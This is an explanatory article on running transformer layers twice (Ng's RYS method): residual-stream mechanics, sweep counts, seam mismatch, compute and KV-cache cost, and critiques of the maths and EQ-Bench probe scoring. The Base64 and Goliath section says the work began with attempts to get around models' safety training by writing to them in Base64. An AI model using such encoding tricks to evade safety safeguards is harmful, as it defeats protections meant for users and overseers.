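# Locating functional circuits in transformer layers with math and emotional-intelligence probes

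## Layers, circuits and where the method came from

A large language model predicts text by passing it through a stack of layers in an order fixed by training. Layer duplication changes that order after training by making the model run some of its layers twice, with the same weights, before continuing. In *LLM Neuroanatomy*, David Noel Ng (2026), a hobbyist researcher in Munich, reported that a model with 72 billion parameters scored better on most tests when it ran seven of its eighty layers twice. Ng found the seven by trying every unbroken run of layers and scoring each altered model on two short sets of questions, one on very hard mental arithmetic and the other on how strongly a person in a social scene would feel certain emotions. When the gains and losses are drawn as a map, they fall into regions, which Ng interprets as the outlines of "functional circuits", stretches of the network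 that carry out a job such as reasoning.

The claim that the map shows circuits needs much stronger evidence than the claim that the scores rose. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of what a layer does.

### Layers and the hidden state

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a long list of numbers. This list is the token's hidden state. Every layer reads the hidden states, computes a change to them and adds the change on. It does so in two steps. Attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. With X for the hidden states entering layer *l*, *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives the arithmetic as

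$$H^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attention}(X^{(l)}) + X^{(l)}, \qquad X^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}(H^{(l)}) + H^{(l)}$$

The "+ X" and "+ H" at the ends are the residual connections, which carry the input past each computation unchanged, so each layer only modifies what it received. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can "think longer" by writing more tokens, but the computation behind any single token stays the same however hard that step is. Running some layers a second time is a way to lift that limit without training.

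The residual form also makes it easy to write down what skipping and repeating do. Call the hidden state *h* and the change a layer makes to it Δ(*h*). Researchers often picture *h* as a stream running the length of the model, the residual stream, into which each layer pours its update. To skip a layer, as the experiments in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) do, one drops its update and hands *h* straight to the next layer. To repeat a layer, one runs it again on its own output:

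$$h' = h + \Delta(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \Delta(h')$$

The second update is generally different from the first, because the layer now computes it from a state that already includes the first. When a range of several layers is repeated, the output of the last layer becomes the input to the first, and the whole range runs again. This is mathematically possible because all the layers read and write lists of the same length, but the first layer may not be able to process its new input usefully.

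### Why the model does not collapse

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit and colleagues (2016) took a trained image-recognition network of 54 residual blocks and deleted blocks at random or shuffled their order. The error rose smoothly. They attributed this to the number of paths through the network. A signal can pass through each block or bypass it on the residual connection, so 54 blocks offer 2^54 paths from input to output. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number but still an enormous one, and the network's error stayed around 0.2. Networks without residual connections break down when their layers are deleted or shuffled.

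Language models behave similarly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely changed how well the model predicted text. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original's prediction accuracy. The changes did the most damage at the ends of the stack, especially at the first layer, and in the middle a swap did less harm than a deletion. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections are the reason here too, because training can build many shallow sub-networks side by side, none of which depends heavily on any single route. The largest model they tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which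 is small by present standards.

Tolerance of skipped layers does not quite carry over to repeated ones, though. When a layer is skipped, the next one receives a hidden state from slightly earlier in the stack, which still resembles its usual input because of the residual connections. When layers are repeated, the first of them receives a state from later in the stack than its usual input. Ng rightly emphasizes that no layer receives the output of a later one during training, so the model has not been trained with this backward connection.

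The main factor seems to be how much the hidden state's format changes between the two points. Prompted by Ng's work, Westerhoff and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They compared the layers' outputs pair by pair, and separately repeated or removed every contiguous block and measured accuracy on a subset of a multiple-choice exam. Both analyses showed the same boundaries. Similarity between layers drops sharply at layer 6, and repeating or removing a block that crosses this point severely damages the model's accuracy. Layers past 25 resemble one another, and removing some of them lowers accuracy only slightly. Repeating layers 18 to 22, the best block, raised accuracy. Westerhoff and colleagues call the result correlational, and it covers only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that both explanations hold, with residual connections making a second run possible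 and a shared format determining where it works without damaging accuracy.

### Two words with two meanings

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, used the terms "probe" and "circuit" before Ng did, but Ng gives both terms different meanings.

Most researchers in the field use "probe" to mean a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states at a particular point in the network to find out what information those states hold. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) is a study of Greek word order that uses this method. The researchers trained a classifier on the hidden states of one layer to tell sentences in the usual order from scrambled ones, then tested it on the other layers. Classifiers from roughly layers 5 to 19 performed above chance on a wide range of layers, which suggests that the middle layers share a common format.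 A classifier trained on layers 20 to 31 failed on the early layers, where it labelled nearly everything as usual word order, including 99.3 per cent of the scrambled sentences.

Ng's probes are sets of questions put to the whole model, which is scored on its answers. If the score changes after a repeat, something inside the model has changed, but the score alone does not show what information a hidden state holds or where the model keeps it. Below, "probe" has Ng's meaning except in discussions of classifiers.

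Even classifier probes have limits that bear on Ng's argument. *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) studies models that make predictions from tables. In these models too, classifiers from different layers can be interchangeable, but removing middle layers from one of the models, TabPFN(v2), caused a significant loss in performance. The researchers interpret this to mean that layers may share a format and still perform different operations. Evidence that middle layers share a format therefore does not establish what those layers do.

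The meaning of "circuit" has drifted further. In interpretability it means a set of specific components, such as neurons or attention heads, that researchers have shown to produce a particular behaviour. Early work on vision networks traced how curve detectors are built from simpler features over several layers. In language models the best-known component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it a more likely prediction. Researchers can identify these components and describe what they do, and they have formal criteria for deciding whether the description is correct.

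Ng uses "circuit" to mean a block of layers that works only as a whole. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, which announced the method on the forum Hacker News, Ng (posting as dnhkng) wrote that repeating one layer or too few does nothing, repeating too many makes the model worse, and repeating a block of about seven helps. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) compares a single layer to one step of a seven-step recipe, which is little use to repeat on its own. This is a reasonable guess about why the size of the block should matter, but nobody had examined the block to identify the steps. Repeating the seven layers took the model from 72 to 78 billion parameters, so this "circuit" holds about six billion of them, whereas an induction head is a small part of one layer.

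### Base64 and Goliath

The idea goes back to two observations from late 2023. Ng was trying to get around models' safety training by writing to them in Base64, which encodes any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Given the encoded form of "What is the capital of France? Answer in Base64!", a capable model of the time replied with a Base64 string that decoded to a correct sentence about Paris. According to Ng, this also worked for creative tasks and for questions that took several steps of reasoning.

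Ng was struck that the model had to decode the question, work out the answer and encode it again within its ordinary passes through the layers. Encoded text also splits into quite different tokens from plain English. Ng supposed that the early layers translate whatever format arrives into some internal representation, and that the late layers translate back. By Ng's own account, this was idle speculation at the time, with no clear way to test it.

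On Hacker News, the essayist gwern objected to the premise that conversations in Base64 lie far outside a model's training data. People store web pages and much else in Base64, on purpose and by accident, and mangled emails are full of it. Ng granted the point but argued that the model must still turn Base64 into a form its usual machinery can handle. Otherwise it would need a complete second set of machinery just for Base64, and a model that chats in Base64 behaves like the same model. This argument from economy is better than the original, which relied on Base64 being unfamiliar. But it gives weaker support to what came next, because it makes translation likely without showing which layers do it or that they sit together at the two ends of the model.

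The other observation was Goliath, a model that a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in November 2023. It splices together two models, Xwin and Euryale, both fine-tuned from the 80-layer Llama-2 70B. alpindale lists the recipe in *Goliath 120B*. Text passes through the first 16 layers of Xwin and then enters Euryale at layer 8, counting from 0. It leaves Euryale after layer 23 and re-enters Xwin at layer 17. The alternation continues to the top layer, for nine slices in all. At each of the eight joins, the hidden state jumps back seven or eight layers. The slices add up to 137 layers, and the model has 118 billion parameters.

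The joined model wrote coherent text even though nobody had trained it. Ng found it decent but not a breakthrough, and was astonished that it worked at all. Ng concluded that hidden states in different parts of the stack must be much more alike than anyone had reason to expect. Since blocks of 16 layers could be stitched together this way, Ng also inferred that the parts that handle input and output were probably smaller than 16 layers. Ng guessed that alpindale had tried smaller overlaps without success, but there is no evidence for this.

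There was more reason to expect this result than Ng allowed. Gwern pointed out in the same thread that people had been adding, swapping and duplicating layers since the first residual networks of 2015. The two parent models also descend from one base model, so they share most of their internal format. Another commenter noted that nothing would make separately trained models give the same meaning to the same position in the hidden state, and that residual connections keep those meanings steady from layer to layer. Goliath is unclear evidence about repetition because it mixes two models and repeats layers at the same time, and its model card has only "Coming soon" where the benchmark results should be.

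### The three-phase hypothesis

Ng used these two clues to form the hypothesis that guided all the later work. It holds that early layers encode the input into an abstract form, middle layers reason in a "universal internal language", and late layers decode the result into text. If so, a model might get better at hard questions without learning anything new if it had more middle layers. The hypothesis can be tested by repeating layers. If it is right, repeating layers near either end should do damage, while repeating some ranges in the middle should help.

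Other research describes phases similar to the outer two. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* reports work by Wu and collaborators in which a model's first layers process each language or type of data in its own terms, before the model converts it into a shared representation. Lad and colleagues instead divide the stack into four stages with blurred edges. The first assembles tokens into words and names, the second builds up features of the text, the third turns these into candidate predictions, and the last sharpens the choice. In their account, the model starts turning towards output about halfway up the stack, much earlier than a short decoding section at the top would suggest. They also have no stage for reasoning. Ng adds the claim that the middle layers *reason*, rather than only sharing a format and gathering information, but neither Base64 nor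 Goliath gives that claim much support.

Ng spent the months up to mid-2024 testing the idea on two gaming graphics cards in a basement. Ng tried 3,240 ranges of layers in Qwen2-72B, which has 80 layers, and found that layers 45 to 51 worked best. Ng repeated those layers in a fine-tuned version of the model and released it as RYS-XLarge, for "Repeat Your Self", which reached the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. In the model card, published under the name dnhkng, Ng promised a paper that never appeared, and later said that the plan to write it had delayed the work for a year. Ng published the method in two blog posts, *LLM Neuroanatomy* on 9 March 2026 and *LLM Neuroanatomy II* later that month. The second came with the code and a scan of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B.

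## Running a range of layers twice, for every possible range

In Ng's public code, *RYS* by dnhkng, a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*) identifies each range of layers that the model runs twice. The model runs layers 0 to *j* − 1, jumps back to layer *i* and carries on from there to the last layer. In a model with nine layers, (2, 7) gives this path:

$$0 \to 1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 6 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 5 \to 6 \to 7 \to 8$$

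Layers 2 to 6 run twice, so the model makes 14 layer passes instead of nine. The pair (0, 0) stands for the unaltered model, because stopping before layer 0 and then starting from layer 0 runs each layer once.

The number *j* refers to the first layer after the range, which is easy to get wrong. Ng's first post gives the best range in Qwen2-72B as layers 45 to 51 in one place and 46 to 52 in another. These are the same seven layers if the first count starts at 0 and the second at 1. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) also numbers its layers from 0 in one formula and from 1 in the next. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both ends, so its window [12, 15] is (12, 16) in Ng's notation. From here on, layer numbers start at 0 and the range excludes *j*. Ng's best range is therefore (45, 52), meaning layers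 45 to 51, and its length is *m* = *j* − *i* = 7.

### How many ranges there are

Let *N* be the number of layers. A range that starts at layer 0 can have *N* different ends, one that starts at layer 1 can have *N* − 1, and so on down to the last layer, which can only form a range by itself. The total is

$$N + (N-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

A sweep also has to score the unaltered model, which adds one.

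| Model | Layers | Ranges | Models to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 666 | 667 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 2,080 | 2,081 |
| Qwen2-72B | 80 | 3,240 | 3,241 |

These numbers are small enough for an exhaustive search, so nobody has to guess in advance where a useful block might lie. This is the main advantage of restricting the method to one unbroken range and one extra run.

### One evaluation, step by step

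The program queues every configuration and loads the model into memory once. For each configuration, it builds a list of layer numbers, like the 14 above, and runs the layers in that order. Repeated layers share the same weights, so the program doesn't copy them. Every token in the question and the answer goes through the full list of layers, including the repeats.

The altered model then answers the questions in both probes using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The program scores the answers, stores the results and takes the next configuration from the queue. At the end, subtracting the unaltered model's score from each altered model's score gives the deltas that fill the map.

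*One Layer, +12%*, a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, repeated the procedure on Qwen3-4B. The blogger first ran the same input five times with greedy decoding and got identical output, so one run per configuration was enough to determine the model's answers to those questions. The sweep of 667 configurations took about nine hours on a single RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card, or roughly 49 seconds for each configuration and its 32 questions. To save time, the blogger abandoned any configuration whose first two maths answers were both garbage, which left its other answers unmeasured.

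Ng's two gaming cards were RTX 4090s. For the newer models, Ng had a Grace-Hopper system, a data-centre machine with 192 gigabytes of fast memory, and did most of the scanning on quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits to save space. The blogger kept the weights at 16 bits and warned that running layers a second time might amplify the errors that quantisation introduces. The example command in Ng's code also limits every answer to 64 tokens, while the blogger allowed 256 for the questions about emotions. These differences may not matter much, but they mean the two maps come from slightly different tests.

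Deeper models take much longer to sweep. There are *N* − *m* + 1 ranges of length *m*, which makes the average length (*N* + 2)/3, about a third of the model. Adding up the layer passes over all ranges gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{N} (N-m+1)(N+m) = \frac{N(N+1)(2N+1)}{3}$$

for each token. This is 32,412 passes for 36 layers and 347,760 for 80. Doubling the depth therefore makes a sweep about eight times as long, even if the layers stay the same size.

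### What a second pass costs

Repeating layers doesn't change the weights or each token's position number, which the model uses to track word order. The blogger lists the unchanged positions as a caveat because their interaction with repetition is unclear in theory. The caveat seems minor, since position numbers mark places in the text and a layer that runs twice is still working on the same text.

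Computation does grow. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, put the cost of each token, relative to the unaltered model, at

$$c = \frac{N+m}{N}$$

where *m* is the number of repeated layers. Repeating nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B makes 45 passes, or 1.25 times the cost. Ng's seven layers out of 80 cost far less, 87/80 or about 1.09, and repeating the whole model would double the cost. The overhead, *m*/*N*, is the same figure without the 1. Sukthanker and Cameron also measured the slowdown on an H100, a data-centre chip. Loops with *c* between 1.25 and 1.29 made each generated token take 1.2 to 1.3 times as long and cut throughput by about a fifth. Sharing the weights does not help with speed, because the chip spends most of this time fetching weights from memory and has to fetch the repeated ones again.

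Running layers twice also takes more memory, for the KV cache rather than the weights. To process a new token, each layer's attention step uses a "key" and a "value" for every earlier token, which the model stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. On the second pass, a layer receives a different hidden state and produces different keys and values, which need their own cache entries. If all layers store equal amounts, the cache grows by the same factor *c*.

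Avoiding this growth is possible, but it changes the computation. In a scheme from Chen and colleagues, each run through the range reads the cache and then deletes the entries it just wrote. One additional run then writes a single entry per layer, so the cache ends up no larger than usual. When they left out this final write, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by almost 59 points. Two programs can therefore repeat the same layers but differ in which cache entries are available to later tokens, so it is risky to compare their scores as if only the choice of layers mattered.

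The models that Ng released need more memory because Ng's exporter writes physical copies of the repeated layers into the file, so that ordinary software can load it. The sweep itself doesn't require these copies.

### The seam

The method's weak point is the seam, the untrained connection from layer *j* − 1 back to layer *i* (6 → 2 in the nine-layer example).

The residual form of the layers shows exactly how unusual the input to layer *i* then is. Write *h*ₖ for the hidden state that enters layer *k* on an ordinary run, and Δₖ for the update that the layer adds. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* (2026) adds up the updates between two points of the stack, which in this notation gives

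$$h_j = h_i + \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \Delta_k(h_k)$$

During training, layer *i* reads *h*ᵢ. On the second pass it reads *h*ⱼ, which differs from *h*ᵢ by the sum on the right, everything the range has just added. This difference depends on both ends of the range. Changing (45, 52) to (45, 60) means that layer 45 reads *h*₆₀ instead of *h*₅₂ on the second pass. Changing (45, 52) to (50, 52) sends *h*₅₂ back to layer 50 instead of layer 45.

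A short jump usually means a small mismatch. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, most of the individual numbers in the hidden state correlate strongly from one layer to the next. But length alone is a poor predictor of the mismatch, because updates can reinforce or cancel one another and some are much larger than others. The break at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is one such large update.

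Rescaling also removes part of the mismatch. In most current models, a layer rescales its input to a standard size before attention and again before the feed-forward network. This mostly cancels a change in the hidden state's size, but not a change in its direction. A hidden state can therefore move a long way and remain usable. The summed updates measure how far it has moved, while Ng's heat maps measure whether the answers got better, so the remark in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* that the two are similar calls for caution.

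Repeating the range also creates a mismatch after it. Layer *j* normally receives a state to which the range has contributed once, but after a second pass the state contains two contributions, and the difference affects all the later layers too. Chen and colleagues consider this the main problem. They illustrate it with a tiny network with three residual layers between an input part and an output part, all trained together. Running the three layers twice raised the average squared error from 0.015 to 2.88, because the result landed outside the region that the output part had learned to handle. With a hidden state of only two numbers, the network makes the mechanism easy to see, but it can't show how much deviation a large model tolerates.

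Ng instead attributes most of the remaining inefficiency to the seam, and suggests a small fine-tune of only the layers there, which Ng had not tried. Someone worried about the later layers would damp the loop by shrinking or averaging the updates, so that the final state stays close to its usual course. The sweeps cannot show which diagnosis is right, because repeating a range nearly always causes both mismatches at once.

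The mismatch can be severe. Lys and colleagues ran every range of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times without damping and tested each altered model on WinoGrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. All of them scored below the unaltered model, some close to chance. They attribute this to hidden states drifting away from those the layers received in training. Their sweep used a small model and one more pass than Ng's, so it does not contradict Ng's gains, but it shows that repeating a middle block is not always safe.

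### Neighbouring ranges overlap

A map with 3,240 cells contains far less evidence than 3,240 independent experiments would, because neighbouring cells describe almost the same model. For example, the configuration (45, 52) in the 80-layer model makes 87 layer passes. Moving the end to 53 adds one pass through layer 52 just before the jump, while moving the start to 44 adds one pass through layer 44 just after it. In both cases the other 87 passes keep their order, though the hidden states differ from the added layer onwards.

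The overlap extends well beyond the nearest neighbours. A range includes layer *k* if it starts at or before *k* and ends after it, which leaves *k* + 1 possible starts and *N* − *k* possible ends. The number of ranges that repeat layer *k* is therefore

$$(k+1)(N-k)$$

Layer 48 of 80, near the middle of Ng's block, appears in 49 × 32 = 1,568 ranges, almost half of the map. The first and last layers each appear in only 80.

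A region of gains on the map does not by itself show that the layers inside it work as a unit, because a single layer can affect many cells. Suppose that running layer *k* twice ruined the model regardless of which other layers were repeated. Every cell with *i* ≤ *k* < *j* would then turn bad, and those cells form a rectangle that would look like a large structure. A single helpful layer could produce a region of gains in the same way, at least where the seam did no damage.

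All the cells also share the same questions. If the model happens to get one maths problem right after a slight change to the hidden state, it may get it right across many neighbouring cells. Agreement between neighbours is therefore much weaker support than the same number of separate experiments would give, although a lone good cell among bad ones is still more likely to be a fluke than one in the middle of a broad patch.

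### Other ways to repeat layers

Once the program accepts any list of layer numbers, nothing limits it to one range and one extra run. The main variants look like this in the nine-layer model:

| Variant | Path | Layer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Range (2, 7) run twice | 0–6, 2–8 | 14 |
| Range (2, 7) run three times | 0–6, 2–6, 2–8 | 19 |
| Layer 4 run three times | 0–4, 4, 4–8 | 11 |
| Ranges (1, 3) and (5, 7), each run twice | 0–2, 1–6, 5–8 | 13 |
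| Each layer of (2, 7) run twice in place | 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 14 |

If a range runs *R* times in total, the compute is multiplied by (*N* + (*R* − 1)*m*)/*N*. Each extra run adds another jump back to the start of the range, and at each jump the state has passed through the range one more time than at the previous jump.

On Qwen3.5-27B, Ng tried repeating each layer individually, running it two to eight times, which gives 64 × 7 = 448 configurations. Even pairs of ranges are far too numerous to test one by one, so for combinations Ng used a beam search, which keeps the most promising candidates at each stage, here 24, and tries adding another block to each. A candidate could repeat the same block again and add at most 56 layers in total. The search measured 3,024 candidates before reaching its 14-hour limit, an average of about 17 seconds each. That is hard to reconcile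 with Ng's remark that an evaluation takes minutes, unless many ran in parallel.

The last row of the table uses the same layers as the first, the same number of times, in a different order. Chen and colleagues call the two orders layer-mode and block-mode. In layer-mode, each layer receives its own output again before the next layer runs, so the model never jumps back over several layers. They prefer layer-mode for mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer sends a token to a few of many small sub-networks. In block-mode, the second pass through the block can send the token to different sub-networks than the first pass did, and the noise builds up. In ordinary dense models the two orders gave broadly similar quality, although that comparison used damped updates. This is some evidence against Ng's comparison of a block to a recipe, which implies that running the whole sequence again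 should help more than doing each step twice.

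## The two probes and how their answers are scored

Each cell in a map depends on the questions that the altered models answer. The six Open LLM Leaderboard tests would have taken days for one configuration and years for a full sweep, so Ng looked for quick substitutes that met three conditions. The answers had to be only a few tokens long, and a program had to be able to mark them without using another model as a judge. The substitutes also had to test different abilities, so that a range of layers that improved scores on all of them was probably doing something general.

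Short answers and automatic marking make a sweep practical to run. The two probes need to test different abilities, because otherwise a red patch on the map might mean only that the model had become better at one kind of question.

### Why Ng gave up on poems

Ng first had the altered models write poems, short stories and metaphors, and used a second language model as a judge to rate them. The same poem could get two different scores, partly because the judge samples its answer from a distribution over possible tokens.

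Ng solved this by reading the distribution itself. The judge rates on a scale from 0 to 9, because each of those digits is a single token, whereas 10 may be one token or two. The program takes the judge's raw score *z*ₖ for each digit *k*, ignores all other tokens and converts the ten raw scores into probabilities. The rating is their weighted average:

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{m=0}^{9} e^{z_m}}, \qquad \hat{s} = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k)$$

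A judge whose probability is split between 5 and 6 now gives about 5.5 every time. The spread of the distribution also shows the judge's uncertainty. When most of the probability was on 7, Ng expected the rest to fall on 6 and 8, but often found little on 5 and 6 and a second peak at 4.

The scoring worked, but the creative-writing probe was too slow for a sweep. Each altered model had to write hundreds of tokens, which the judge then had to read, and this would have taken weeks on Ng's two graphics cards. Ng therefore dropped the probe, so the maps don't show whether repeating layers helps or harms long, free-form text.

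### The maths probe

The maths probe has 16 questions about very large numbers. For example, the model has to calculate the cube root of 18228885506341, the product of two 14-digit numbers, and a cube root multiplied by 43. It must give the nearest whole number without written working. Ng wrote the first questions by hand and generated random numbers to fill out the set.

Answering is not quite the single leap of intuition that Ng's description suggests, because the model writes a long number over several tokens, with the earlier digits in its context. But it has to produce the leading digits first, without any written working. Some of the questions are also easier than they look. Ng's featured example, the cube root of 74,088,893,247, is 4,200 to the nearest whole number, and a model that has seen 42³ = 74,088 has little left to work out.

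Models often got these questions almost right. They left off the last digit, swapped two digits in the middle, or wrote the correct number followed by a stray character that the program could not read. Ng suspects that tokenisation causes these errors, since some tokenisers split 123456789 into chunks of two or three digits. Such splitting cannot explain the errors in Qwen models, whose tokeniser gives every digit its own token.

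Marking answers right or wrong would have given these near misses no credit. With 16 questions, it would also have allowed only 17 different totals, which is very few for ranking thousands of configurations. Ng therefore wrote a function that gives partial credit.

Let *a* be the correct answer and *e* the model's answer. If one has fewer digits, the function adds zeros to its right-hand end until both have the same number of digits, *L*. Call the padded numbers *a′* and *e′*, and let *p* be the number of zeros added. The score is

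$$s = \left(1 - \frac{|a' - e'|}{\max(a', e')}\right)\left(1 - \frac{p}{L}\right)$$

The first bracket is one minus the relative error, and the second is a penalty for having the wrong length. Both simplify. One minus the relative error equals the smaller padded number divided by the larger, and the penalty equals the shorter length divided by the longer:

$$s = \frac{\min(a', e')}{\max(a', e')} \times \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}$$

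In Ng's example, the correct answer is 4302459 and the model writes 430245. Padding turns the model's answer into 4302450, which gives a size ratio of 0.999998. Because the model wrote six digits instead of seven, the score is about 6/7, or 0.857.

The cube root of 18228885506341 is 26318 to the nearest whole number. Different answers to that question would score as follows:

| Answer | Size ratio | Length ratio | Score |
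|---|---|---|---|
| 26318 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 26138 (two digits swapped) | 0.993 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 26000 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.988 |
| 25999 | 0.988 | 1 | 0.988 |
| 263180 (one zero too many) | 1 | 5/6 | 0.833 |
| 2631 (last digit missing) | 0.9997 | 4/5 | 0.800 |
| 36318 (first digit wrong) | 0.725 | 1 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.877 | 1/5 | 0.175 |
| 26,318 with the comma left in | none | none | 0 |

The last row follows from the function's first step, which returns zero for anything Python cannot convert into a whole number. A correct answer with a comma or a trailing letter therefore scores zero unless another part of the program removes the extra character first.

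### What earns marks in arithmetic

Ng's function scores an answer by how close it is in size to the correct one. When the correct answer is 26318, 25999 scores 0.988 with only its first digit right, while 36318 scores 0.725 with four of its five digits right. The blogger at Austin's Nerdy Things describes the scorer as giving credit for correct digits, which these scores contradict.

A rough guess therefore does surprisingly well. Suppose a model picks a five-digit number completely at random, with every number from 10000 to 99999 equally likely. With *a* = 26318, the size ratio is *x*/*a* for guesses *x* below the answer and *a*/*x* for guesses above it, so the average score is about

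$$\frac{1}{90000}\left(\int_{10000}^{a}\frac{x}{a}\,dx + \int_{a}^{100000}\frac{a}{x}\,dx\right) \approx \frac{11259 + 35132}{90000} \approx 0.52$$

The figure varies with the leading digits of the correct answer, from about 0.26 for answers just above a power of ten to about 0.67 for answers near 60000. Getting only the number of digits right therefore earns about half the marks on many questions.

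The scoring is even more lenient for long numbers. The product of 78313086360375 and 88537453126609 is about 6.93 × 10²⁷, which has 28 digits. A model that wrote a 7 followed by 27 zeros would score 0.99. If it left out one zero, its answer would be about ten times too small but would still score 0.955, because the penalty for a missing digit is only 1/28, compared with 1/5 for a five-digit answer. Under this formula, the multiplication questions hardly test multiplication beyond the first digit or two.

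If a model's 16 answers were all 1 per cent off and repeating some layers made them all exact, the average score would rise by only 0.01. Turning a single unreadable answer into a correct one would add 1/16, or 0.0625. A gain of several hundredths is therefore weak evidence of more exact calculation, because it must come mainly from answers that had been badly wrong in size, had the wrong length or could not be read.

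On the small probe, Ng scores the unaltered Qwen3.5-27B at 0.8763, so the model was losing the equivalent of about two questions out of 16. In the sweep on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, Qwen3-4B started at 0.305. If the blogger's scorer works like Ng's, random numbers of the right length would probably have scored higher, and many of the model's answers must have been unreadable or the wrong length. A repeat could raise that score a great deal just by getting the model to write a complete number.

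On Hacker News, a reader suggested forcing the model to write only digits, or checking how much probability it gave to the correct ones. Ng, posting as dnhkng, replied that this would still be difficult because many combinations of tokens can spell the same long number. That is a fair objection to adding up probabilities in models with multi-digit tokens, but it matters little for Qwen models, where only one sequence of tokens spells each number. It also does not apply to forcing digits, which would have been a useful control because any gain that remained could not have come from fewer stray characters.

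Ng's maths score has no correction for guessing, so the lower half of its scale is hard to interpret. A more recent benchmark, described in *The NCRI domains*, handles guessing better by estimating what guessing would score at each level of difficulty. It measures how much a model can work out with its written reasoning turned off. A program generates the questions, which cover 19 domains and 76 levels, so the designers can set how hard they are. The benchmark then fits a single ability score to all the results with a Rasch model, in which success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty.

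### The emotion probe

The other probe uses questions from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding that appeared in December 2023. Psychologists often have to interpret the answers to emotional-awareness tests made for people, but EQ-Bench avoids this by asking for numbers. The model reads a dialogue written by GPT-4 involving conflict or tension, then rates how strongly one character is likely to feel each of four emotions.

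The *EQ-Bench* documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation tool, includes part of one item, in which Robert tells Claudia to be practical for once and she replies that, to him, practicality means bulldozing. The model rates how remorseful, indifferent, affectionate and annoyed a character is. Ratings can be zero, but at least one of the four must be higher. The prompts average about 1,550 characters, much longer than a question about a cube root, but the answer is only four labelled numbers.

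Ng's first post gives the rating scale as 0 to 100, but the blogger, who ran Ng's own question files, gives it as 0 to 10. The reference answers in EvalScope's item fit the smaller range. The 100 probably comes from the benchmark's total score, which is out of 100. EvalScope divides that total by 100 to report it on a 0-to-1 scale, which Ng's emotion scores also use.

EQ-Bench has had two ways of turning ratings into a score. The original version rescales the model's four ratings so that they add up to 10 and compares them with reference ratings that also add up to 10. With *x̃* for the rescaled ratings and *r* for the reference, an item scores

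$$s_1 = 10 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} |\tilde{x}_i - r_i|$$

Only the proportions between the emotions count here. Version 2 keeps the ratings as the model wrote them and compares them with a new set of references. It converts the gap *d* on each emotion into a penalty, which is small for small gaps and climbs steeply between 2 and 5:

$$f(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d = 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{6.5}{1 + e^{-1.2(d-4)}} & 0 < d \le 5 \\[6pt] d & d > 5 \end{cases} \qquad s_2 = 10 - 0.7477\sum_{i=1}^{4} f(d_i)$$

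A gap of one point gives a penalty of 0.17, two points 0.54, three points 1.50, four points 3.25 and five points 5.00. According to EvalScope, the constant in front of the sum makes random answers score zero on average. The benchmark averages the item scores and multiplies the average by 10 to get a total out of 100.

For the quarrel between Robert and Claudia, the old reference is 2, 3, 0, 5 and the new one is 0, 6, 0, 7, in the order remorseful, indifferent, affectionate, annoyed. These are the scores out of 10 for several possible answers:

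| Ratings | Original formula | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 0, 5 | 10.0 | 8.1 |
| 0, 6, 0, 7 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 0, 6, 0, 6 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 0, 3, 0, 3 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10, 0, 10, 0 | −6.0 | −14.7 |

The two references differ by more than scale. The original includes some remorse and version 2 has none, so a perfect answer under version 2 scores only 6 under the original. Unlike the value of a cube root, the "correct" emotions are a matter of judgement.

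The version 2 score also depends on both emotional understanding and a tendency to give high or low ratings. Ratings of 0, 6, 0, 6 and 0, 3, 0, 3 identify the same emotions in the same proportions, but the first set scores 9.9 and the second 6.4. A change inside the model that only scaled up its ratings could therefore raise its score on scenes like this one, though it would not affect the score under the original formula.

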